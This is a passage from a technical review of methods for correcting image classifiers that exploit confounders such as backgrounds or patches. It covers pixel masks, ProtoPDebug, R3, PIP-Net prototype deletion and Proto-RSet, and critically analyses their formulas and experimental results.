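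These tests are necessary because the repaired network's maps are no longer independent evidence. Training directly rewarded the network for keeping its gradients off the background, so a clean map could mean that the network stopped using the agar or only that its gradients stopped showing that use. With the ordinary colour photographs, even the maps stayed partly on the background under every setting the researchers tried.

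People were also less involved than the term "human in the loop" suggests. Schramowski and colleagues simulated the interaction, and the biologist contributed one general rule. The rule was valuable, but the experiment doesn't show how well a network would recover if people corrected maps one by one and sometimes made mistakes.

The paper also tests a repair that needs no gradients. It adds copies of training images with the same labels but random values in the marked pixels, so the network learns to ignore those pixels. On pictures of clothing with a misleading patch, one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48 to 82 per cent, and three copies raised it to 85 per cent, the same as with the penalty. A simulated user who never made a mistake supplied the corrections.

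### Why a mask does not carry over to the next image

A mask marks pixels in one image, so an auditor cannot use a single mask to make the network ignore the sea in every image. In the formula, the row $A_n$ applies only to image $n$, and an image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. Suppose an auditor masks the lower half of a seabird photograph because it shows only water. In the next photograph the bird may be swimming there, and the same mask would teach the network to ignore the bird.

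Bontempelli and colleagues regard the annotation effort as the main weakness of repairing models with pixel masks, because people have to annotate a substantial number of images individually before a complex network improves. Masking all 5,994 training photographs in CUB would take about 50 hours at half a minute each. Pixel masks can also supervise prototypes, as in the IAIA-BL method, but the limitation is the same.

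How many masks a network needs depends on the confounder. In a test with tiny coloured images, Ross and colleagues made a network switch to a different rule with masks for only 50 images, or 0.2 per cent of the data, as long as every training step included some of them. But the pixels to ignore were always the four corners, so the same mask fitted every image. Masks were also easy to define in the sugar beet experiment, because the entire background was irrelevant and the outline of the leaf disc determined the mask.

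Masks are least useful when the confounder overlaps with the object. In the compression experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, the artefacts covered the whole photograph, including the bird, so an auditor who masked every affected pixel would leave the network no image to classify.

Bontempelli and colleagues argue that feedback on a prototype avoids repeated corrections, because a person who rejects a patch of sea rejects it wherever it appears. That would make repair less work, but it isn't evidence that people would notice the sea more easily among prototypes than in saliency maps. No study has turned up that gives one group saliency maps and another group prototypes for the same confounded data, although there has been no thorough search for one. It is plausible that prototypes make a confounder easier to find, but this is untested as far as the available evidence goes.

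## Forbidding confounded prototypes and retraining the network

Bontempelli and colleagues argue that deleting a confounded prototype and continuing training is a fragile repair, because the confounder still helps the network classify the training photographs, so another prototype can learn it. A developer can prevent this by freezing the remaining prototypes and refitting only the last layer. But if the confounder was enough to classify the training photographs, the other prototypes may never have learned anything useful.

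Two examples come from networks trained on bird photographs with an added coloured square. In one, both prototypes of a species responded to the square, so deleting them would have left the species with none. In the other, an extra training term kept the two prototypes apart, and one responded to the square while the other matched something irrelevant. These are extreme cases, since each species had only two prototypes and the square perfectly identified the species.

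ProtoPDebug, the method that Bontempelli and colleagues propose instead, keeps the prototype and forbids what it matched. (The developers of Proto-RSet, a later method based on deletion, have compared the two.)

### One round of ProtoPDebug

For each prototype, the program retrieves the training images with the highest similarity scores, five in the bird experiments and ten in an X-ray experiment. It marks the area of each image where the prototype responded, and a person judges whether that area shows a confounder. If it does, the program cuts out the box containing 95 per cent of the prototype's activation, runs this cut-out through the convolutional layers, and adds the resulting vector to a set of forbidden patches.

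The person can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them. For example, snow may be good evidence for a class called "winter" but not for "wolf". If a prototype has matched a sensible patch, the person can add that patch to a set of valid ones.

Training then resumes with a penalty for matching forbidden patches and, optionally, another for failing to match valid ones. The next round starts from the retrained network, and the process ends when the person finds no more confounders. In practice, the process is less automatic, because the code that Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2023) released requires a person to answer "yes", "next" or "remember" for each patch and then save the cut-outs by hand.

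### The forgetting and remembering losses

Let $K$ be the number of classes, $P_y$ the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden patches and $V_y$ its valid patches. With $s$ as the similarity score, the forgetting and remembering losses are

$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in P_y,\ f\in F_y}s(p,f)$$

$$\ell_{\text{rem}}=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\ \min_{p\in P_y,\ v\in V_y}s(p,v)$$

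ProtoPDebug adds a forgetting loss and a remembering loss, each multiplied by a weight, to the usual ProtoPNet loss. The forgetting loss measures the strongest match between a prototype of the class and a forbidden patch, and training lowers this loss by moving the prototype away from the patch. The next table shows how the match score falls with distance, using the method's value of $10^{-8}$ for $\epsilon$. The last column gives the resulting penalty for one of 20 species at a weight of 100, as in one of the bird experiments.

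| Squared distance from the forbidden patch | Similarity score | Addition to the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 46.1 |
| 0.01 | 4.62 | 23.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 1.1 |

For comparison, guessing at random among 20 species gives a cross-entropy of 3.0. The penalty for a prototype close to a forbidden patch therefore dominates the loss, and training will move the prototype away even if the network temporarily classifies worse. The penalty matters much less once the squared distance exceeds 1. Bontempelli and colleagues also froze the pretrained convolutional layers, so training mainly changes the prototypes.

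One correction can affect photographs that nobody has reviewed. Suppose a prototype lies at a distance of 0.1 from a forbidden patch of sea, and a patch of sea in another photograph lies 0.2 from the forbidden one. The prototype is then at most 0.3 from the second patch, and its score there is at least 2.5. If training moves the prototype to a distance of 1 from the forbidden patch, it will be at least 0.8 from the second patch, and its score there will be at most 0.94.

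This works only if the network represents the two patches similarly. Suppose a patch of choppy grey water lies at a distance of 1.5 from the forbidden patch. The water patch's score starts at 0.4 or less, but the prototype may move towards it and end up only 0.5 away, which would raise the score to 1.6. The forgetting loss would be satisfied even though the prototype would still respond to water.

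The cut-out's vector may also be some distance from the one the prototype matched, because the cut-out lacks the surroundings that influenced the cell's vector in the photograph.

The remembering loss works in the opposite direction and raises the weakest match between a prototype of the class and a valid patch. If someone marks both a head and a wing as valid, this loss also pulls the head prototype towards the wing, because the minimum is taken over every pair of prototype and valid patch. A large weight could blur prototypes that were already good. Bontempelli and colleagues switched the remembering loss off for the birds and gave it a weight of only 0.01 for the X-rays.

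### IAIA-BL and its pixel masks

The experiments compare ProtoPDebug with *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), which corrects prototypes with a mask for each image. *IAIA-BL* adapts ProtoPNet to mammograms. Its network classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (clearly bounded), indistinct or spiculated (with fine spikes), then uses this classification to estimate whether the mass is malignant.

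An ordinary ProtoPNet had picked healthy tissue as a prototype for spiculated margins. To prevent this, a radiologist marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. For the other images, rectangles around the lesions served as rough masks. The added loss is

$$\text{FineLoss}=\sum_i\Big(\sum_{p\in P_{y_i}}\lVert m_i\odot A_p(x_i)\rVert+\sum_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\lVert A_p(x_i)\rVert\Big)$$

where $A_p(x_i)$ is the map of similarity scores for prototype $p$ on image $x_i$, enlarged in the first sum to the size of the mask. The mask $m_i$ is 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 at relevant ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. If a prototype scores 3 and 4 at two irrelevant pixels and 10 at a relevant one, the first sum grows by $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The second sum penalises prototypes of the other classes wherever they respond.

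This resembles the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, but it acts on score maps instead of gradients. Each mask still corrects only its own image, whereas ProtoPDebug's losses are computed over classes and apply no matter how many photographs contain the confounder.

Barnett and colleagues obtained the following results on 78 test images. AUROC is the probability that the network ranks a random image of a class above a random image of another class. The other rows show how much of the most strongly activated 5 per cent of pixels lay within the area the radiologists had marked.

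| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 with Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Activation inside the lesion (%) | 94 | 51 | 45 |
| Activation on the relevant margin (%) | 41 | 24 | 21 |

The masks probably moved the prototypes onto the lesions. How much the masks contributed is less clear, because IAIA-BL also averages each prototype's nine best-matching cells, whereas the ProtoPNet in the comparison used only the best one. The confidence intervals for the AUROC values overlap widely. All images came from one hospital system, so the test could not show whether the network would do better than the models it was compared with on images with different confounders.

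Even with IAIA-BL, 59 per cent of the strongest activation lay outside the relevant margin. Yang also notes in *FPN-IAIA-BL* that prototype models for this kind of task tend to use large areas of an image when only a small part is relevant.

### Coloured squares on three species

Bontempelli and colleagues first compared the two methods on a confounder they made themselves. They took five CUB species and added a coloured square at a random position to the training photographs of three. Each of these three species had a different colour of square. The test photographs had no squares. The model had two prototypes per species and used a VGG-16 as its underlying network.

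ProtoPDebug received three cut-outs at the start of training, one for each square. IAIA-BL received either three masks or masks on 5, 20 or 100 per cent of the training photographs. The researchers also trained an uncorrected ProtoPNet on the photographs with squares and another on clean photographs. They compared the networks by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of photographs assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of a class's photographs that are assigned to it).

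All the networks classified the training photographs almost perfectly, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem. On the test photographs, ProtoPDebug matched the network trained on clean data. IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than the uncorrected network. It improved with more masks, but did not match the network trained on clean data even with a mask on every image. These results are averages over at least 15 training runs per method, so luck in a single run does not explain the ranking.

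Poor tuning is not an obvious explanation either, because Bontempelli and colleagues chose IAIA-BL's weight by its F1 on the test photographs, which should have favoured it, although they tried only four widely spaced values. A likelier reason is that each cell has a large receptive field. A mask penalises activation on the square itself, but a cell next to the square also receives some of its colour, so a prototype could detect the square from just outside the mask. The researchers did not test this.

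Identical squares are close to an ideal case for ProtoPDebug because a cut-out of one represents all the others almost perfectly. The researchers also supplied the cut-outs themselves, so the experiment tests the repair but not whether anyone would have noticed the squares. Even in this case, some of ProtoPDebug's prototypes came to represent water, which nobody had forbidden.

In all these experiments, the researchers switched off projection, the step that replaces each prototype with the vector of a real training patch. They had noticed that projection tended to draw prototypes towards confounders, and they didn't want to put the uncorrected ProtoPNet at an unfair disadvantage. But without projection, a prototype is no longer tied to one training patch, so a person can judge it only by the patches it matches best. A developer who wants the original form of explanation would have to project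 the prototypes after the repair and check them again.

### Natural backgrounds and lay participants

The second experiment used backgrounds that occur naturally in CUB. To find species for which the background matters, Bontempelli and colleagues edited the test photographs so that each species appeared against the background of another. They compared a ProtoPNet trained on whole photographs with one trained on birds without backgrounds, and chose the 20 species with the largest difference in F1. They trained a network on these 20 species and corrected the five that were most confounded when the comparison was repeated.

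The judges were lay people recruited through Prolific, with a new group of ten for every round. They saw one highlighted patch at a time and said whether it covered some part of the bird or only the background. A patch counted as a confounder if at least eight of the ten chose the background.

| Round | Patches shown | Background | Bird | Less than 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
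| Second | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| Third | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

Participants took six seconds per image on average, and their agreement was 96 per cent. A bonus for agreeing with the others may have raised this figure slightly, but high agreement is unsurprising because it is easy to tell a bird from a branch. In *HIVE*, people had to decide whether two patches were similar, which is much harder, but an auditor looking for backgrounds does not need to share the network's sense of similarity.

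At first, the prototypes of two species responded to branches and those of a third to the sky. The corrections removed most of these matches, but a prototype of a previously unaffected species began to respond to the sea. Participants flagged the sea in the second round, and in the third they accepted all ten prototypes.

A confounder can return in another form because the forgetting loss only penalises what the developer has forbidden, and doesn't favour the bird over a different part of the background. As long as the sea helps to identify a species in the training photographs, the ordinary loss favours prototypes that detect it. A developer who stops after one round could therefore replace a known confounder with an unknown one.

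The third round ended in acceptance even though three patches in the table showed background, because the rule required only that a prototype's single best match show the bird. A stricter rule would have led to a fourth round.

The next table compares the network before any correction with the final network. Activation precision is the share of a prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird, and the table lists it separately for each of the two prototypes.

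| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27 / 0.93 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

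Mean F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.69, but the flycatcher and the violetear, which had the worst prototypes at the start, account for four-fifths of the gain. The other three species gained 0.04 on average. The sparrow's prototypes moved onto the bird but its F1 barely changed, so a prototype can avoid the background without distinguishing species well.

Bontempelli and colleagues report that mean activation precision rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The ten published values before correction average 0.72, so the gain may be closer to 0.18 than to 0.22. After correction, the two prototypes for each of four species have the same value, and those for the fifth differ by 0.01. Two prototypes that matched different body parts would be unlikely to agree so closely, so many of the prototypes may be duplicates.

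The experiment also lacks a control for additional training. Each round continued from the previous network, so the corrected network had trained longer than the uncorrected one. More training on the same photographs would probably not move prototypes off the background by itself, but it could explain some of the smaller gains in F1. The researchers did not run IAIA-BL in this experiment, so its failure on the squares may not carry over to natural backgrounds.

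### Chest X-rays from different sources

The third experiment was a more realistic test of whether a repair holds up. The task was to distinguish chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from X-rays without disease. Earlier research had shown that classifiers trained on these images rely on signs of an image's source. The training set combined 250 positive images from one collection with 7,390 negative ones, most or all from another. The test set of 597 positive and 1,147 negative images came from two further collections.

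This time the researchers judged the prototypes without outside participants. They forbade only obvious confounders, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body, and said that a medical expert could have given more detailed feedback about the lungs. F1 on the test images rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after three corrections.

Removing obvious confounders raised F1 by a large amount, but the final value is still low, and the network does not recognise the disease reliably. In the experiment with squares, F1 was averaged over the classes. If the same is true here, labelling every test image positive would give 0.26, and tossing a coin would give 0.49. The uncorrected network did label too many images positive, which fits this reading. ProtoPDebug thus seems to have turned a network that failed completely on new sources into one slightly better than a coin toss.

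The X-rays provide the only evidence for the remembering loss. Without this loss, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. When nearly every region that helps on the training images is a confounder, forbidding one region after another may leave the prototypes with no useful region to match. Valid patches give them one, but someone has to be able to recognize a valid patch, which is easier in images of birds than in X-rays of lungs.

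### From ten prototypes to two thousand

ProtoPDebug's participants reviewed ten prototypes per round, while a full ProtoPNet for CUB starts with 2,000. At five images per prototype and six seconds per image, one person would need about 17 hours per round, or 50 hours for three rounds. Drawing a mask on every training photograph would take just as long at half a minute each. With two prototypes per species, as in these experiments, three rounds would take about ten hours. The time saved by judging prototypes instead of drawing masks depends on how many prototypes the network has and how often the confounders return.

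They also depend on the number of judges. The three groups of ten spent about four hours in total on the five species, whereas one person could have masked all 150 training photographs of those species in about an hour and a quarter. But with 96 per cent agreement, one or two judges would probably have been enough.

Bontempelli and colleagues chose the five species because their backgrounds caused the most trouble, so an average species would presumably gain less. The published averages don't show how the corrections affected the network's 15 uncorrected species. Forbidding a patch might make room for better prototypes for those species, or the large penalty might disrupt their existing ones.

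A harder limitation to fix is that participants only had to separate bird from background, so they could not have reported a confounder on the bird itself. In every round, they would have missed the JPEG compression artefacts that misled the networks in the experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues. Forbidding a cut-out with these artefacts would not have helped much either, since it would have penalised the bird's head along with them.

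ProtoPDebug also depends on the highlighted area being in the right place. It locates that area with the stretched grid of scores that Xu-Darme and colleagues found unreliable, so people may forbid a branch that the prototype never matched. The forgetting loss would then have little effect, and the same prototype might reappear in the next round. The rapid fall in background patches, from 19 to 3, suggests that this was not a major problem here.

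### Learning from a sample of human ratings

Having people judge every prototype again in each round takes a lot of work. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (Li, Netzorg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called R3, in which people rate only a sample and a neural network learns to predict their ratings. This reward model then scores all the prototypes.

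Six Mechanical Turk workers rated each sampled pair of a photograph and a prototype's activation map from 1 to 5. The rating depended mainly on how much of the highlighted region lay on the bird. A 5 meant more than 80 per cent, and a 1 meant none. Raters could add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part was. The researchers collected ratings for 700 pairs and used 500 of them for training.

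The reward model looks at a photograph and an activation map and returns a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. It learns from comparisons between two rated examples, $a$ and $b$, by estimating the probability that people prefer $a$:

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}$$

If two examples have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that the first is rated higher is 69 per cent. Comparing the examples in pairs turns 500 ratings into about 49,000 training comparisons. On new examples, the model picked the higher-rated one in a pair 90 per cent of the time, but this figure covers only the clearer cases, because Li and colleagues left out pairs whose average ratings were within half a point of each other.

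R3 replaces prototypes with a very low average reward. It tries random patches from training photographs of the same species until it finds one whose average reward exceeds a threshold. Prototypes with a somewhat low reward stay, and R3 moves them so as to maximise

$$\sum_i\frac{r(x_i,p)}{100\,\lVert z_i-p\rVert^2+1}$$

where $z_i$ is the cell of photograph $x_i$ nearest to the prototype $p$. Halving a distance of 0.1 raises the term for a photograph with a reward of 0.8 from 0.40 to 0.64, but the term for one with a reward of 0.2 only from 0.10 to 0.16. The prototype therefore moves mainly towards patches that people would rate highly. Finally, R3 retrains the whole network with the ordinary ProtoPNet loss.

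In the ResNet-34 network, R3 replaced 349 of the 2,000 prototypes and moved 702. The next table shows the results on CUB, in per cent, for networks with ten prototypes per species.

| Underlying network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the edits | Accuracy after retraining | Activation precision before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 / 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 / 92.2 |
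| ResNet-50 | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 / 83.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 / 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 / 87.6 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 27 points when R3 changed the prototypes without adapting the rest of the network. Retraining restored the lost accuracy and usually raised it one or two points above the original. Results on 196 car models were similar, though the researchers had to collect new ratings and train another reward model.

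The ratings' contribution to the accuracy is uncertain, because Li and colleagues report no network that trained for as long without the edits, and none in which random patches replaced the same number of prototypes. The test photographs also had their natural backgrounds, so a network that relied on the background would have lost little accuracy. Testing the networks with swapped backgrounds, as Bontempelli and colleagues did, would have shown whether R3 makes them less dependent on confounders.

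The rise in average reward, from 0.47 to 0.60, is weaker evidence than it looks, because R3 chooses its edits with the same reward model that measures the result. Activation precision doesn't depend on that model, so it better supports the claim that prototypes moved onto the birds. But it measures almost the same thing as the rating scale, so it can't show whether people understand the new prototypes better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that raters saw each photograph separately, so a prototype can be rated highly even if it matches a head in one picture and a wing in another. They also found that some high-reward prototypes ended up as duplicates.

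R3 can reduce accuracy if its reward model is poor. Li and colleagues combined their networks into an ensemble, which had an accuracy of 82.9 per cent before R3. After R3, its accuracy was 84.4 per cent with a reward model trained on 500 ratings, 80.2 per cent with 200 ratings and 77.7 per cent with 100. About 300 ratings, or 1,800 individual judgements, were needed to match the original accuracy. That is far fewer than the 10,000 judgements ProtoPDebug would need to review 2,000 prototypes once, but the two methods have different aims. R3 improves prototypes on average, while ProtoPDebug lets a person identify a particular confounder and forbid it.

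R3's retraining step also provides indirect evidence about relapse. It doesn't penalise prototypes for returning to the background, so by Bontempelli and colleagues' argument, some should drift back. Yet mean activation precision was 86.1 per cent before retraining and 86.8 per cent afterwards. Relapse may be less common when each species has ten prototypes and the background only loosely predicts the species than when a coloured square reveals the class.

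## Deleting prototypes and reweighting the rest

R3 and ProtoPDebug both retrain a network after people have judged its prototypes. A developer can instead change only the last layer, leaving the convolutional layers and the prototypes as they are. The simplest edit of this kind, plain deletion, sets all last-layer weights of an unwanted prototype to zero. The network still computes the prototype's similarity score for every picture, but the score no longer affects the classification. Plain deletion takes almost no computing time, and the prototype can't regain its influence unless someone retrains the network.

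The drawback of deleting a prototype is that the remaining weights stay the same, even though they were trained to work together with the deleted one. In the trained version of the toy example, the woodpecker's score of 7.0 consists of 4.6 from the head prototype and 2.4 from the wing prototype, and the sparrow scores 0.7. Suppose the "head" prototype had actually learned the tree trunk, and a person deletes it. The network still classifies this photograph as a woodpecker, with a score of 2.4. But a woodpecker with a half-hidden wing might score only 0.5, and the network would then call it a sparrow.

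Chen and colleagues, who introduced ProtoPNet, noticed that some of its prototypes focused on the background and proposed a pruning step to remove them after training, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025). Researchers later used deletion to target a particular confounder.

### Switching off PIP-Net's prototypes

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, tried this on photographs of skin lesions from the public ISIC collection. Half of the photographs of benign lesions contain coloured calibration patches, and none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A network can therefore learn that a coloured patch means "benign".

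To find the confounded prototypes, the researchers used existing masks that outline the coloured patches. They flagged a prototype if at least 20 per cent of the image regions where it appeared overlapped with a mask. They set the weights of the 43 flagged prototypes to zero, which left 75 in use. They also pasted coloured patches into malignant test photographs to see whether this changed the network's classification. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

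| Test photographs | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign, with a coloured patch | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1 | 65.7 |

With 361 malignant photographs in the test set, these percentages mean that the network recognised 242 cancers in the unaltered photographs but only 33 once they contained a patch. After deletion, it recognised 237 with the patches present. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the unaltered test set would have preferred the confounded network, which was 0.6 points better.

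Plain deletion probably worked well because the confounding patch was missing from half of the benign training photographs, so the network had to learn other signs of a benign lesion. Before the edit, an average of 13.6 prototypes contributed to the classification of a benign photograph with a patch. Afterwards only 2.6 did, and these were nearly always enough to classify the photograph correctly. If every benign photograph had contained a patch, the network might not have learned any other signs.

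The repaired network still did 3.6 points worse on malignant photographs with a pasted patch than on unaltered ones. Some remaining prototypes may still respond slightly to patches, since the rule kept any with less than 20 per cent overlap. The pasted patches may also have covered useful parts of the photographs.

Nauta and colleagues present this as the first demonstration that humans can correct PIP-Net by disabling prototypes, but in this experiment they used masks to choose the prototypes. They point out that a person could have gone through the 119 prototypes the network used instead. That is plausible for brightly coloured patches, though they did not try it.

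In the other example, people did find the confounder by looking at the prototypes. The network had learned to detect hip fractures in X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 responded only to one kind of view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. Immobile patients often have a broken hip, so the view alone predicts a fracture.

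After the researchers deleted these prototypes, the network gave a score of zero to roughly half of the images with that view. PIP-Net has no negative weights, so a zero for every class means that it detected no evidence for any of them, and it abstains. For a hospital, an abstention is safer than a diagnosis based on how the patient was lying. However, the deletion may have gone too far, because a fracture also looks different from that angle and some of the 20 prototypes may have responded to actual fractures. Nauta and colleagues report how many images lost their scores but not the accuracy of the edited network.

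They suggest refitting the last layer after such a deletion. They mention that other researchers had repaired ordinary networks this way, using a small set of images without the confounder.

### All the last layers that are nearly as good

Proto-RSet, which Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) developed for ProtoPNets in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, also relies on refitting. Unlike the suggestion, it refits the weights on the original training data, which includes the confounder.

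The method computes a Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is below a chosen limit. The name refers to the observation that many different models are often about equally good at the same task. If a person objects to part of one model, another in the set may perform as well without that part.

Computing this set for a whole neural network is not feasible, so Donnelly and colleagues train one ProtoPNet and then fix its features and prototypes. Each training photograph then has a fixed similarity score for each prototype, and only the last-layer weights can vary. The loss is a convex function of these weights, so ordinary gradient descent can find its lowest value.

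Let $w^*$ be the best weights and $\ell(w)$ the loss for any other weights $w$. The method approximates the loss around the best weights by a quadratic function:

$$\ell(w)\approx\ell(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)$$

There is no linear term because the slope is zero at the lowest point. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the loss curves upwards when the weights move away from their best values. If $\theta$ is the highest acceptable loss, the acceptable weights are those for which

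$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\le\theta-\ell(w^*)$$

These weights fill an ellipsoid centred on $w^*$. In most of the experiments, the loss limit was 1.1 times the best loss. *ElliCE* (2026), which uses the same construction for a different purpose, notes that the set is exactly an ellipsoid for linear models with a regularised squared error. ProtoPNets use cross-entropy, so the ellipsoid is an approximation for them.

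To delete prototype $j$, the program takes the slice of the ellipsoid where $w_j=0$. The slice is also an ellipsoid, so a person can delete further prototypes the same way. If the slice is empty, no acceptable weighting exists without prototype $j$, and the program reports that it can't delete the prototype.

The size of $H$ would normally make this impractical. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, the last layer has 400,000 weights, and $H$ has 160 billion entries, which take up 640 gigabytes at four bytes each. Donnelly and colleagues therefore connect each prototype only to its own class, which leaves one weight per prototype and reduces $H$ to 16 megabytes. (They give 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, apparently because they counted bits as bytes, but the saving is the same.)

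With this restriction, the entries of $H$ have a simple meaning. For two prototypes of the same class, the entry is an average over the training photographs of

$$s_i\,s_j\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the two similarity scores and $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the class. The entry is large when both prototypes score high on the same photographs and the network is undecided about them. In that case one prototype can stand in for the other.

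### A deletion with two prototypes

Suppose a network has two prototypes of the same class with best weights of 2 and 1, and the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Plain deletion of the first prototype moves the weights from (2, 1) to (0, 1), a change of (−2, 0). The loss rises by

$$\tfrac12\,\big(2\cdot(-2)^2\big)=4$$

If the second weight may rise from 1 to 2 at the same time, the change is (−2, 1) and the loss rises by

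$$\tfrac12\,\big(2\cdot(-2)^2+2\cdot1\cdot(-2)\cdot1+2\cdot1^2\big)=3$$

With an allowed rise of 3.5, the acceptable set includes deletion with reweighting but not plain deletion. Any second weight between about 1.3 and 2.7 would be acceptable, and 2 is best.

In general, the smallest possible rise in the loss from deleting prototype $j$ is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}$$

For the first prototype, $(H^{-1})_{11}=2/3$, so the formula again gives a loss increase of 3. For the second, it gives an increase of 0.75, and the first weight rises to 2.5. Deleting both would raise the loss by 7. A person could therefore delete either prototype but not both, and the program would label whichever one remained as indispensable.

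Deleting a prototype can shift the weights substantially. When Donnelly and colleagues deleted one prototype of the least auklet, a small seabird, the weight of another prototype of the same species rose from 5.0 to 9.0. This helps if the other prototype recognises the bird. But if both prototypes in the example above respond to the sea and the reviewer has noticed only the first, deleting it shifts weight to the second, and the network relies on the sea almost as much as before. The reviewer therefore needs to check the prototypes again after each deletion, starting with those whose weights went up.

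The quadratic approximation can also underestimate the loss after a large change. For example, if the correct one of two classes leads by 5 points on a photograph, the network is 99.3 per cent certain and the photograph's loss is 0.007. A deletion that removes the entire lead raises the loss to 0.69, but the approximation predicts only 0.12. Proto-RSet's guarantee therefore applies to an estimate of the training loss and doesn't extend to new photographs.

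### Deleting prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues deleted up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each of 18 networks, one for each combination of six architectures and three datasets (birds, cars and dogs). Test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Computing the set took less than 20 minutes per network, and each deletion took at most a few seconds.

For comparison, the researchers tested three other ways of changing the last layer. The first, plain deletion, lowered accuracy substantially. The second retrained the last layer with a penalty on the weights of the deleted prototypes, but the penalty didn't force those weights to zero, and some of the prototypes regained influence. The third, which the researchers call hard removal, kept the deleted prototypes' weights at exactly zero and refitted all the others. According to the paper's text, hard removal also preserved accuracy,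 but according to the caption of the corresponding figure, it was the penalty method that did so.

If the text is right, the accuracy comes from refitting the remaining weights rather than from computing a whole set of models. The set adds speed and a warning when a deletion would hurt performance. Deleting random prototypes is also a mild test, because most have substitutes. A prototype that detects a strong confounder may have a high weight and no substitute, which makes $\Delta_j$ large.

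### Thirty-one people and a hundred coloured squares

The main experiment with people used an artificial confounder. The researchers added a coloured square at a random position to every training photograph of 100 of the 200 CUB species, with a different colour for each species. Each square was a fifth of the photograph's width and height. They trained many ProtoPNets on these photographs and chose one with a large gap between training and validation accuracy, which suggested that it relied on the squares.

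The chosen network had 1,509 prototypes. The researchers judged 27 of them clearly confounded, meaning that the box around the prototype and its three most similar training patches all showed squares.

The researchers recruited lay participants through Prolific and asked them to delete every prototype that focused entirely on an added colour patch. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers excluded 20 because they had either found no more than two of the 27 clear cases or deleted more than two prototypes from photographs without a patch. The results therefore describe the 31 people who did reasonably well at the task, about 60 per cent of those who finished.

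On average, these 31 people deleted 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes, including 2.1 minutes of computing. The researchers then used each person's deletions as feedback for three other methods. They ran ProtoPDebug, which penalises prototypes for matching forbidden patches, once per person with all of that person's feedback.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (percentage points) |
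|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Plain deletion | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Deletion with a penalty and retraining of the last layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Donnelly and colleagues emphasise that Proto-RSet needed roughly a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's computing time. The difference in total time is smaller, because looking at the prototypes took a person about 31.5 minutes with any method. The whole job would take about 34 minutes with Proto-RSet, 40 with retraining of the last layer and 125 with ProtoPDebug. Marking the bad prototypes first and then retraining the last layer once would therefore save most of the same time over ProtoPDebug. Proto-RSet saves more time when a person wants to see the effect of each deletion before deciding on the next, since its 2.1 minutes of computing covered many such updates, while the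 other methods' times covered only one run.

The participants' speed shows how easy the squares were to spot. If they looked at all 1,509 prototypes, they spent about 1.3 seconds on each. The lay judges in the ProtoPDebug experiment took six seconds per image to tell a bird from a natural background.

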